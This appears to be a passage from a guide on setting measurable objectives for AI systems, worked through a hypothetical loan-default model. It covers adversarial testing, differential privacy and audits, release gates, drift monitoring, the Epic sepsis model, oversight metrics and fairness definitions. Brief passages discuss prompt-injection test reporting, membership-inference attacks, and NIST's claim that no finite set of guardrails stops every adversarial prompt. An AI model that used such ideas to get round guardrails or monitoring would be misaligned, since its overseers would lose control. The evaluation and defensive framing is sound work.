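Buyers can't easily compare developers on this metric. A VentureBeat table from mid-2026 lists results at several numbers of attempts for Anthropic, a single score for OpenAI, and no published prompt-injection test for Google's Gemini models. A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, may narrow these differences. It went out for comment in May 2026 and has separate clauses on what testers assume the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria. It also states that its measures cannot guarantee protection against all attacks.

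The lender's objective could read: "Testers who know which inputs the model uses, but not its internal workings, shall get 20 attempts to remove the flag from each of 300 correctly flagged applications, and may change only entries that staff do not verify. They shall succeed on no more than eight applications." Meeting this objective would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that such an attacker succeeds against less than 5 per cent of flagged applications.

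### Differential privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. For example, an outsider who knows a woman's details might work out that her loan was in the data, and therefore that she once borrowed from the lender. Differential privacy limits how much her record can affect what the outsider sees.

Imagine training the model on dataset *D*, which includes her record, and again on *D*′, which is the same except that it leaves her out. Training involves randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

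Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The parameter ε, which people often call the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any result can become because of one person. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

The parameter δ allows a small exception to that limit. Near and Darais (2023) point out in a draft for NIST that a procedure could publish one random person's full record and still satisfy the definition if δ exceeded one divided by the number of people in the data. With 10,000 borrowers, δ should therefore be far below 1 in 10,000.

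The standard way to train such a model is DP-SGD. In each round, the software picks a random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the model. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds random noise before it updates the model. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model, and some groups can lose more accuracy than others. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on a standard set of small images. The best accuracy was 60 per cent at an ε of about 1, and exceeding 80 per cent required an ε of about 8. Models trained without privacy protection exceed 99 per cent.

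In March 2025, NIST published its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge claims of differential privacy. In NIST's announcement, co-author Gary Howarth says that there is no simple way to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations have to decide each time. The 2023 draft described an ε of 1 or less as conservative and noted that many deployments had used values between 1 and 20.

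Near and Darais also explain three limits that an objective should take into account:

- The guarantee may cover a single record or a whole person. If a borrower has had four loans, protection for each loan is weaker than protection for the borrower.
- Budgets add up. If the lender retrains on the same data four times a year with ε = 0.5 each time, the total can reach 2.
- The guarantee does not stop inferences that someone could make without a person's data. If the model learns that self-employed people default more often, this affects self-employed applicants who were never in the data.

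### What a privacy budget guarantees

A membership test tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Here a true positive is a record that was in the data and that the test correctly identifies. The definition of differential privacy limits every such test, including ones nobody has invented:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a test with a false positive rate of 10 per cent could identify up to 74 per cent of the records. The actual protection may be stronger than this figure suggests, because a procedure that satisfies the definition for one pair of values also satisfies it for many others, and they all limit the attacker at once.

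In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, Kulynych analyses a procedure with these parameters that adds noise drawn from a bell curve. Its combined guarantees mean that the best possible test would identify only about 22 per cent of the records at the same false positive rate. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) found a limit of 61 per cent for one image classifier, whereas the usual pair of parameters would have allowed 99.95 per cent.

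Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a single number, μ, for procedures that it describes well, including DP-SGD. A guarantee of μ means that a membership test is at least as hard as using one draw to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. Kulynych's example has a μ of about 0.5. Using μ also makes comparisons safer. A lender that compared two suppliers by ε alone could choose the less private one, because a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

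### A proof and a test

The proof behind a privacy budget gives an upper bound on leakage. Testers can get a lower bound by attacking the training procedure themselves, which researchers call an audit. They plant an unusual record, often called a canary, train many models with it and many without it, and try to tell which are which. Suppose they train 1,000 models of each kind. Their test correctly picks out 300 of the models that had the record and wrongly picks 20 of those that did not. Leaving out δ, which is tiny here, the lower bound is

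ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

The raw rates give an estimate for ε of ln(0.30 / 0.02), or 2.7. To allow for chance, auditors use the lower confidence bound for the first rate and the upper one for the second, which gives a lower bound of ln(0.272 / 0.031), or about 2.2. If the lender's supplier had promised ε = 2, the promise would be false. If the testers had picked out only 60 models with the record, the lower bound would have been 0.4. That result would not have disproved the supplier's claim, but the true ε could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2, or higher if the proof was wrong.

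Audits have found models that leak more than their reported privacy guarantees allow. Many developers shuffle their data and go through it in order, because this is faster than drawing a random batch each time, but report the guarantee for random batches. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited models trained this way. With a claimed ε of 1.0 and batches of 100 records, they measured at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, so whether the shortcut passed the audit depended on the configuration.

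*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler mismatch. Many published proofs leave out a step in which the software divides the noisy total by the batch size or by an expected size based on the number of records in the dataset. That number differs by one between *D* and *D*′, so the division can leak information. In audits on small datasets, four implementations, three of them built on Meta's widely used Opacus library, leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed.

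Passing a privacy audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, this can reassure clients at a stated level of confidence. That overstates what a pass shows unless the audit uses a strong attack, and they acknowledge that a worthless audit that approves everything would meet their basic definition of correctness.

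Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes outlying records during training. Existing audits then gave a lower bound on privacy loss near zero, although the proved upper bound had not changed. Either the filtered procedure is more private than the proof can show, or the audits miss some of the leakage. An objective based only on the audit would reward developers for defeating the known tests.

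| | Proved bound | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Leakage is no higher than this | Leakage is at least this high |
| Attacks it covers | All, including unknown ones | Those the testers tried |
| How it misleads | The software differs from the procedure in the proof | The testers miss a stronger attack |
| Main cost | Accuracy, because of the noise | Computing, because of repeated training |

Auditing large models takes a lot of compute, and faster methods that need only one training run tend to give looser bounds. When a model has no privacy guarantee, membership tests are the main evidence available. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applies a strong test to language models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the test scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and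 1 is perfect. The score is an average over many records, so a few unusual ones could be much easier to identify.

The loan model is small enough for the lender to require both a proof and an audit: "For each borrower, all versions released in a year shall together satisfy ε ≤ 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and an outside audit of the actual training software shall not find a lower bound on ε above the proved upper bound." The audit is useful even when the proof is correct, because two models with the same ε and δ can leak different amounts in practice, depending on settings such as the batch size and the number of training rounds (*How to DP-fy Your Data*, 2025).

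### Release gates

At the release gate, the lender uses these results to decide whether to release the system. The system may pass only if it meets set acceptance tests, and the lender has to decide beforehand which failures block release. A failure should block release if it could cause serious harm that the lender cannot undo, or if it makes the other test results meaningless. For other failures, the lender can restrict how it uses the model until the developers fix the problem.

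| Failed test | Consequence | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on the 2024 loans | No release | Nobody |
| Calibration | Staff may see flags, but the lender may not set interest rates from the probabilities | The board's risk committee |
| Limits on grave hazards | No release | Nobody |
| Listed disturbances | No release until the application form rejects the faulty entries | The board's risk committee |
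| Attacks on flagged applications | No release until staff verify the entries that testers exploited | The board's risk committee |
| Privacy proof or audit | No release | Nobody |

The model has to pass each test separately, so large samples are important. A good model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 53 per cent chance of passing them all. Managers who see good models fail by bad luck will soon ask for exceptions.

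Exceptions should be granted by someone who does not gain from an early launch, which rules out the head of the lending business. NIST advises organisations to check that testers and those in oversight roles have enough independence and resources. Each exception should state the reason, the safeguard that replaces the failed test and an expiry date. The lender should also count its exceptions, because testing is only a formality if most failed models are released anyway. An internal exception cannot waive a legal requirement.

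The gate also depends on test data that the developers have not seen. prEN 18282 repeats the AI Act's distinction between validation data, which developers use to tune a trained system, and testing data, which provide an independent evaluation before release. If developers tune on the test data, they select for luck as well as quality. Suppose they build 20 models, each with a true positive rate of exactly 70 per cent, and test them all on the same 400 defaulters. Chance moves each score by about 2.3 points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 74 per cent on average, just enough to pass, but would score only about 70 per cent on new loans.

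Test data can leak in less obvious ways. The same borrower may have one loan in the training data and another in the test data. Developers may fill in missing incomes with an average that includes the test loans, or a tester may tell them which kinds of borrower the model got wrong. The lender can reduce these risks by separating the data by borrower before any other preparation, giving only testers access to the test data, and recording each use.

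A failed attempt also uses up the test data, because the developers have then learned something about them. Fresh loans are scarce when each takes 24 months to show whether the borrower defaulted. The lender should divide its 2024 loans into several sealed sets at the start, each with at least 400 defaulters, and open a new one only when a revised model is ready for the gate. With three sets, the developers get three attempts before they have to wait for more loans to mature.

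## What can be measured once the system is in use?

Suppose the loan model passes every test at its release gate in March 2027 and the lender starts using it. The tests used loans from 2024, but the model will judge people who apply in 2027 and later, when rents, interest rates and jobs may be quite different. The test results therefore become less reliable over time, even if nobody changes the software. This decline is easy to overlook. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that predictions can get worse while the usual measures of computer health, such as memory use, stay normal.

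### Two kinds of drift

Drift can be a change in the mix of inputs, P(*x*), where *x* is an applicant's data. If the lender starts advertising to students, more applicants will have low incomes and short credit histories. Drift can also be a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is whether the applicant defaults. If rents rise sharply, people with the same income and debts as before will default more often.

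The table divides applicants into three bands by the model's score and shows what each change might do.

| | Low-risk band | Middle band | High-risk band | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 50% of applicants, 2% default | 30% of applicants, 10% default | 20% of applicants, 30% default | 10% |
| After the advertising | 40% of applicants, 2% default | 30% of applicants, 10% default | 30% of applicants, 30% default | 12.8% |
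| After the rise in rents | 50% of applicants, 4% default | 30% of applicants, 15% default | 20% of applicants, 40% default | 14.5% |

The advertising brings the lender riskier applicants, but each score still indicates the same risk as it did at release. The rise in rents makes the model understate the risk in every band, so the lender has to retrain or replace it.

Credit analysts often track the mix of scores with the population stability index. With *e* for a band's share of applicants at release and *a* for its share now, the index adds up one term per band:

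PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

For the advertising, this gives

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06

The index is below the usual alarm level of 0.1, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. If loan officers check everyone in that band by hand, their workload has also grown by half. The index cannot detect drift like the rise in rents, where it is exactly zero because the same share of applicants falls in each band as before.

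The index also varies by chance. If nothing has changed and the release sample is large, it averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new applicants. With three bands and 1,000 applicants, that average is 0.002, so a value of 0.06 is a real shift even though it is below the alarm level. With ten bands and 100 applicants, the average is 0.09, and a small branch would get a false alarm about one month in three.

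Nirujan and colleagues describe a study by Lewis and colleagues, who introduced artificial drift before release and checked which metrics tracked the resulting loss of performance. One metric gave an early warning, while another was a more stable indicator of lasting decline. The lender could run a similar test by reweighting its 2024 loans to imitate a recession.

An alarm does not show what caused it. A new web form that sends monthly income where the model expects yearly income could shift the scores much as a recession would. If the developers then retrained the model on the faulty entries, they would build the mistake into it.

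### Outcomes that come late

Comparing predictions with outcomes would show the effect of the rents, but a default can take 24 months to appear, so the lender must wait until April 2029 for full results on loans made in April 2027. Other AI systems have this problem too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) lists the lack of good outcome data among the barriers to monitoring. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it describes difficulties more than it offers methods.

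The lender can watch for earlier signs of default, such as missed payments. Suppose 4 per cent of the 2024 borrowers missed a payment in their first six months. If 6 per cent of the new borrowers do, the lender has a warning 18 months before it knows how many will default. The warning is only as reliable as the link between early missed payments and later defaults, which a generous payment holiday could weaken or remove.

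Loans also have to be compared at the same age. If a lender divides all its defaults so far by all its loans, growth alone will make it look safer, because its newest loans have had little time to default.

Nirujan and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that uses a language model to extract likely diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the output of imaging AI. Hospital staff then investigate the disagreements. The extracted diagnoses can be wrong, so someone has to test the language model too.

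### Outcomes that never come

Refused applicants leave the same gap in the lender's live records as in its test data. If the lender had refused everyone the model flagged among the 10,000 borrowers in the first test, it would have made 8,400 loans, 300 of which would have defaulted. The model caught 700 of the 1,000 defaulters, but the lender's records would show only 300 defaulters, none of them flagged, and would omit the 900 good borrowers who were refused.

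One figure can still be measured, the default rate among people the model did not flag, which is 300 of 8,400, or 3.6 per cent. This rate is worth watching alongside the share of applicants flagged, because flagging more people could by itself lower the rate.

Making small loans to randomly chosen flagged applicants would help to recover the rest, and can also test a model before release. If the lender makes these loans to 5 per cent of flagged applicants, or 80 of 1,600, and 35 default, the estimated precision is 44 per cent, with a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. The harms would include leaving those 35 people with debts they could not repay.

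Doctors often can't run such an experiment, because it would mean withholding care from patients a model has marked as at risk. If they treat those patients and the treatment works, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Drift metrics compare the present with the time of release, so they don't detect a model that was unsuited to a site from the start. The best-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a US company that sells software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

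In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019. They measured how often the model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. It did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the 76 to 83 per cent on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model flagged 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its true positive rate), and 12 per cent of its flags were correct (its precision), according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

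Part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which one of the researchers calls imprecise and not clinically meaningful in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, so alerts that told doctors nothing new didn't count toward the model's accuracy.

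Michigan's result fell between the best and the worst. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this version ranged from 47 to 83 per cent on the same measure.

The first version used one fixed formula at every hospital. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes both. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second version through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, while the first ran silently in the background. The second version ranked patients correctly 82 to 92 per cent of the time.

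For a fair comparison, the researchers set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Precision was then 13 to 26 per cent, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. The cut-off needed, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients. The health-care reporter Vaidya quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying that the company already advises customers to validate its models locally.

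These results may somewhat overstate the accuracy of the alerts. Clinicians saw the new alerts, and the study counted sepsis partly by whether they ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that helped it count as correct. The sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study did not test whether fewer patients died.

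### Whether people correct the system

Suppose loan officers overrule 160 of 1,600 flags and grant the loans, and 120 of those borrowers repay. The officers were right 75 per cent of the time. If they had chosen which flags to overrule at random, they would have been right about 56 per cent of the time, because 900 of the 1,600 flagged applicants would repay a loan. So the officers notice something that the model misses. The lender can't make the same calculation for the 1,440 flags the officers upheld, because those applicants got no loan.

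The override rate, here 10 per cent, is hard to interpret on its own. A rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent, or that officers click "accept" without reading. The lender can test whether officers are reading by seeding errors, which means adding invented files with an obviously wrong flag to their work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the lender can be fairly confident that they catch at least 70 per cent of errors this obvious.

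The lender also needs seeded files in which the flag is right, because an officer who overruled everything would catch every error. The officers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are invented. If one file in five is seeded, they will be unusually alert. Seeding one in 200 is closer to ordinary work, but the lender then needs 10,000 files to collect 50 results.

Researchers have paid less attention to how people oversee and interact with AI than to the software itself. Nirujan and colleagues found relatively few studies with concrete mechanisms for human oversight. Human interaction with AI made up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored.

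### Complaints, incidents and repairs

Complaints can reveal errors that no one thought to test for, but they are a poor way to estimate the number of errors. If the model wrongly flags 900 good borrowers and the lender upholds 12 complaints, complaints have revealed about one error in 75. Rao and colleagues cite research that found people may not report a problem if it takes too much effort or if they don't know they can. The lender should therefore also measure how many refused applicants knew that a model was used in the decision. If complaints rise after the lender starts telling applicants this, the rise is probably a good sign.

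An incident rate needs a definition of an incident. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so their totals are hard to compare. The lender might count every case where a system fault changed a decision or sent someone's data to the wrong place, and report the number per 10,000 applications.

Suppose the faulty web form goes live on 1 March. Staff notice the fault on 15 March, fix it on 18 March and finish reviewing the affected decisions on 10 April. The time to detect is 14 days, the time to repair is 3 days, and the review takes another 23 days to finish. At 100 applications a day, the fault affected about 1,700 people. Faster detection would have helped far more of them than a faster repair.

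The time to detect covers only the faults that somebody has found. When a team discovers a fault from two years ago, its average detection time gets worse even though its monitoring has improved. The lender should report the longest detection time as well as the median, and should not reward staff for a low incident count.

### What NIST's proof establishes

Security test results also go out of date, because attackers keep looking for new methods. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. NIST presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

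The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's result that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev considers the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*", where the prompt is one that a policy blocks. The statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of length *n* or less.

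If a checker could verify the statement for one of them, a program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and then output that prompt. This program would need only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for a large *n* it would be shorter than *n* bits. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't verify any of these statements, although many are true.

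Vassilev proved a limit on what a checker can verify about the length of programs. He infers that some prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the theorem. The policy already blocks the prompts in the proof, and the unprovable statement is not about whether a filter stops them. His conclusion also fails for a filter that blocks every prompt, since no prompt would get past it, though such a filter would be useless.

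NIST's advice holds even without the proof, because attackers have kept finding new ways into systems that passed earlier tests. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Organisations can measure all of this, for instance by tracking the share of successful attacks that their own testers found first.

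### Logs

To calculate most of these metrics, the lender needs to record each application's inputs, score, model version and cut-off, the officer's decision with the reason for any override, and eventually the outcome. An auditor can test this log by rerunning the model on 50 old applications. If the scores don't match, the log is incomplete or the lender has lost track of its model versions. The log also holds a lot of personal data, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

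Developers seem to record much less than this. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 public software projects that had shown some concern for responsible AI in their code or discussions. Of 340 sampled logging statements, 73.2 per cent recorded no metric and 5.0 per cent recorded the model's performance. The study found that developers did not log metrics for fairness, privacy or explanations, even though the projects used tools that calculate them. Banks and hospitals may log more in their private systems than volunteers do in public code.

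### Forty-four studies of responsible AI in production

The 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues gives a broad view of what researchers have built for this phase. The team found 2,590 records in six databases and kept 29 studies after removing duplicates and screening. They added 11 by following citations and four from the programmes of 2026 conferences, for a total of 44. The two screeners agreed weakly, with a kappa of 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts. They settled conflicts by discussion, but another pair might well have chosen a rather different set of studies.

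Drift checks are technically mature. Several systems run them separately from the predictions so that users don't have to wait, and one phishing message detector signalled drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Automated gates are also maturing. Some block a new version when a test fails or a required record is missing, some set stricter conditions for riskier uses, and one system can withdraw a model already in use if it breaks a fairness limit. People still have to define "fair" as a rule that a computer can check, and notice when that rule is out of date.

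Alert fatigue is a recurring complaint. Suppose the lender checks 40 metrics every day and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, which gives about 146 false alarms a year. If there are three real problems that year, about 2 per cent of the alarms are worth acting on, and staff will learn to ignore them. The review cites evidence that some teams switch their monitoring off. A lender should therefore track the precision of its alarms as well as its flags.

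Many of the 44 studies propose a design or test a prototype, and fewer show long-term use in real operation. The mechanisms are also uncommon in public code. One of the studies, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that developers were much more likely to adopt simple tools for tracking experiments than tools for monitoring drift or checking a model after release. The phishing detector's 18 seconds is evidence that the software is fast, but most of the studies have not tested whether people respond well to such alarms over years of use.

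### Triggers, actions and retirement

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a group of Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes, treats thresholds set before release as provisional, since only real use can show whether a system is worth having. That is sensible, but crossing a provisional threshold still needs a consequence, so an objective for this phase should state what triggers a response and what the response is. "The lender shall monitor drift" states neither, and the lender could meet it by producing a chart that nobody looks at.

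| What the lender watches | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' scores | In a month with at least 1,000 applicants, the stability index exceeds 0.1 or the high-risk band exceeds 25% | The data manager finds the cause within five working days, and nobody retrains the model before then |
| Early missed payments | More than 5.5% of a quarter's borrowers miss a payment within six months | The lender stops setting interest rates from the model's probabilities until testers have checked them |
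| Loan officers | They catch fewer than 40 of 50 seeded errors | A second officer reviews every refusal until they pass a new round |
| Mixed-up files | One applicant's score reaches another applicant's file | Staff switch the model off within an hour and review the affected decisions within ten working days |
| Borrowers without a flag | More than 5% default within 24 months | The lender retires the model within 30 days |

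The figures are invented, but the lender should set its own before release, before anyone has a reason to adjust them to excuse poor results. It should also give named staff the authority to switch the model off without asking the head of lending first, and rehearse the switch to whatever replaces it. The lender can't carry out the action in the last row of the table if the old scoring system no longer runs or the officers have forgotten how to judge an application without a score.

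An old version of a system can stay in use long after a better one is released. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first. A retirement objective therefore needs a date by which every user has stopped, and a supplier can meet that objective only if it knows who the users are.

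Some of the work continues after the model is retired. The lender will not know for another 24 months whether a borrower defaults on a loan the model influenced on its last day, and an applicant the model flagged that day may complain months later. Until then, the lender has to keep the logs and keep someone responsible for them.

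## Why is fairness hard to measure?

The lender's release gate has no fairness test yet, though the lender wrote one at the start of the project. That test allows a gap of at most two percentage points between the rates of wrong flags for applicants under 30 and for older applicants. It relies on one definition of fairness. Researchers have proposed dozens, and a model that satisfies one common definition usually fails another.

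### Four definitions

Equal selection rates, which researchers also call statistical or demographic parity, require the model to flag the same share of each group:

Pr(flag | under 30) = Pr(flag | 30 or over)

The moral idea behind this condition is that each group should get its share of a benefit, here loans, perhaps because one group looks riskier only as a result of past injustice. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could meet the condition by choosing carefully among older applicants and carelessly among young ones. And if the groups default at different rates, a model that predicted every default perfectly would fail it, even though the model would never flag a good borrower.

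Equal error rates compare people who would go on to behave in the same way:

Pr(flag | repays, under 30) = Pr(flag | repays, 30 or over)

Pr(flag | defaults, under 30) = Pr(flag | defaults, 30 or over)

The idea is that a good borrower should not face a higher risk of refusal because of other people in the same group. Hardt and colleagues call the pair of conditions "equalized odds" and also propose a weaker version, "equal opportunity", which covers only people who would repay. The lender's two-point limit is an approximate form of equal opportunity. One argument for such conditions is that they shift the burden of poor predictions from the group to the lender, who can collect better data.

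Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires a flag to mean the same thing in both groups:

Pr(defaults | flag, under 30) = Pr(defaults | flag, 30 or over)

If 80 per cent of flagged older applicants would default but only 50 per cent of flagged younger ones, a loan officer would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on age. Requiring flagged applicants to have the same default rate in each group removes that reason. Calibration within each group extends this requirement from flags to predicted probabilities.

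Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require similar people to have similar chances of each outcome. For a flag and any two applicants *x* and *y*, this means

|Pr(flag | *x*) − Pr(flag | *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* measures, from 0 to 1, how different the two applicants are for the purpose of getting a loan. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this definition with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. An ordinary cut-off violates it. If the loan model flags everyone above a 25 per cent probability of default, it flags an applicant at 25.1 per cent and clears one at 24.9, so two nearly identical people have chances of 1 and 0. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be partly random, so that the chance of a flag can rise gradually.

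Finding *d* is the harder problem. Somebody has to decide whether a 24-year-old with a short, clean credit history is similar to a 50-year-old with a long one, and much of the disagreement about fairness is over judgments like this. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose the measure and keep it open to public criticism. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

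The three group definitions avoid this problem because they need only flags, outcomes and group membership. But Hardt and colleagues prove that tests that use only this information cannot distinguish some situations that people might judge very differently. For example, one model might flag applicants for missed rent and another for living in a student district, and both could produce the same table of counts.

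### A model that passes and fails

Suppose 1,000 people from each age group apply, and the lender somehow knows who would default. The figures are new, and the default rates are higher than among the lender's past borrowers because the applicants include people it would have refused.

| | 30 or over | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Flagged, would default | 140 | 280 |
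| Flagged, would repay | 60 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | 20% |
| Approval rate, if the lender refuses everyone it flags | 80% | 60% |

The model catches defaulters equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But it wrongly flags good borrowers under 30 at nearly three times the rate of older ones, and the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. A lender advertising the first two results and a consumer group complaining about the other two would both be telling the truth.

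The gap in wrong flags also matters if a flag raises the price of a loan instead of blocking it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that when a decision-maker chooses between two penalties, the expected difference in penalty between groups is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' flag rates. If flagged borrowers pay 12 per cent interest and others pay 7 per cent, good borrowers under 30 pay on average 5 × (0.20 − 0.075), or about 0.6 percentage points, more than good older borrowers.

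### Where the conflict comes from

The lender can't remove this conflict by training more carefully. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *v* for precision, the earlier formula for precision was

*v* = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with *f* gives *vf*(1 − *b*) = *tb*(1 − *v*), and therefore

*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

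This is Chouldechova's identity. For older applicants, it gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.429 × 0.7, or 7.5 per cent. For younger applicants, only the first factor changes, to 0.667, which raises the rate to 20 per cent. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must therefore differ whenever their base rates do. The only exceptions are a model that never wrongly flags anyone and one that catches no defaulters.

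Developers can choose where the inequality appears. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups. Its precision is then 64 per cent for older applicants (140 of 220 flags) and 82 per cent for young ones (280 of 340), so flags against older applicants would be wrong twice as often.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool had equal precision for both groups. Each side described its own metric correctly. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found recorded reoffending rates of 51 per cent for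 Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. By the identity, equal precision and equal true positive rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the tool also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high-risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They require calibration within each group, the same average score for both groups' defaulters, and the same average score for both groups' good borrowers. Call those averages *p* and *q*. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

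*b* = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*, which gives *b* / (1 − *b*) = *q* / (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, but the left-hand side is 0.25 for the older applicants and 0.667 for the young ones. Both equations can hold only if *q* is 0 and *p* is 1, so the model must predict perfectly. The two exceptions are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any scores, whether they come from loan officers or software.

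*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three ideals: equal distributions of scores, equal distributions of scores among people with the same outcome, and equal meaning of each score. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, because if the groups' data differ at all, the model will fail some further criterion. But a criterion here can require the groups to match on any average, even the share of applicants who own a bicycle, and few people would call every such mismatch unfair.

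### How close is close enough?

These theorems concern exact equality, which an objective rarely requires. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners will often accept differences of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points, and that many models can then satisfy several definitions at once. They studied which combinations of precision and error rates are mathematically possible. With a five-point tolerance, they found many such combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

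They also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would keep precision and both error rates close across groups. In data on loans in Taiwan, where 20.9 per cent of women and 24.2 per cent of men defaulted, they found suitable selections of every size they tried. At these base rates, if the loan model had precision and a true positive rate of 70 per cent for both sexes, its false positive rates under the identity would be 7.9 per cent for women and 9.6 per cent for men, which is within the lender's two-point limit.

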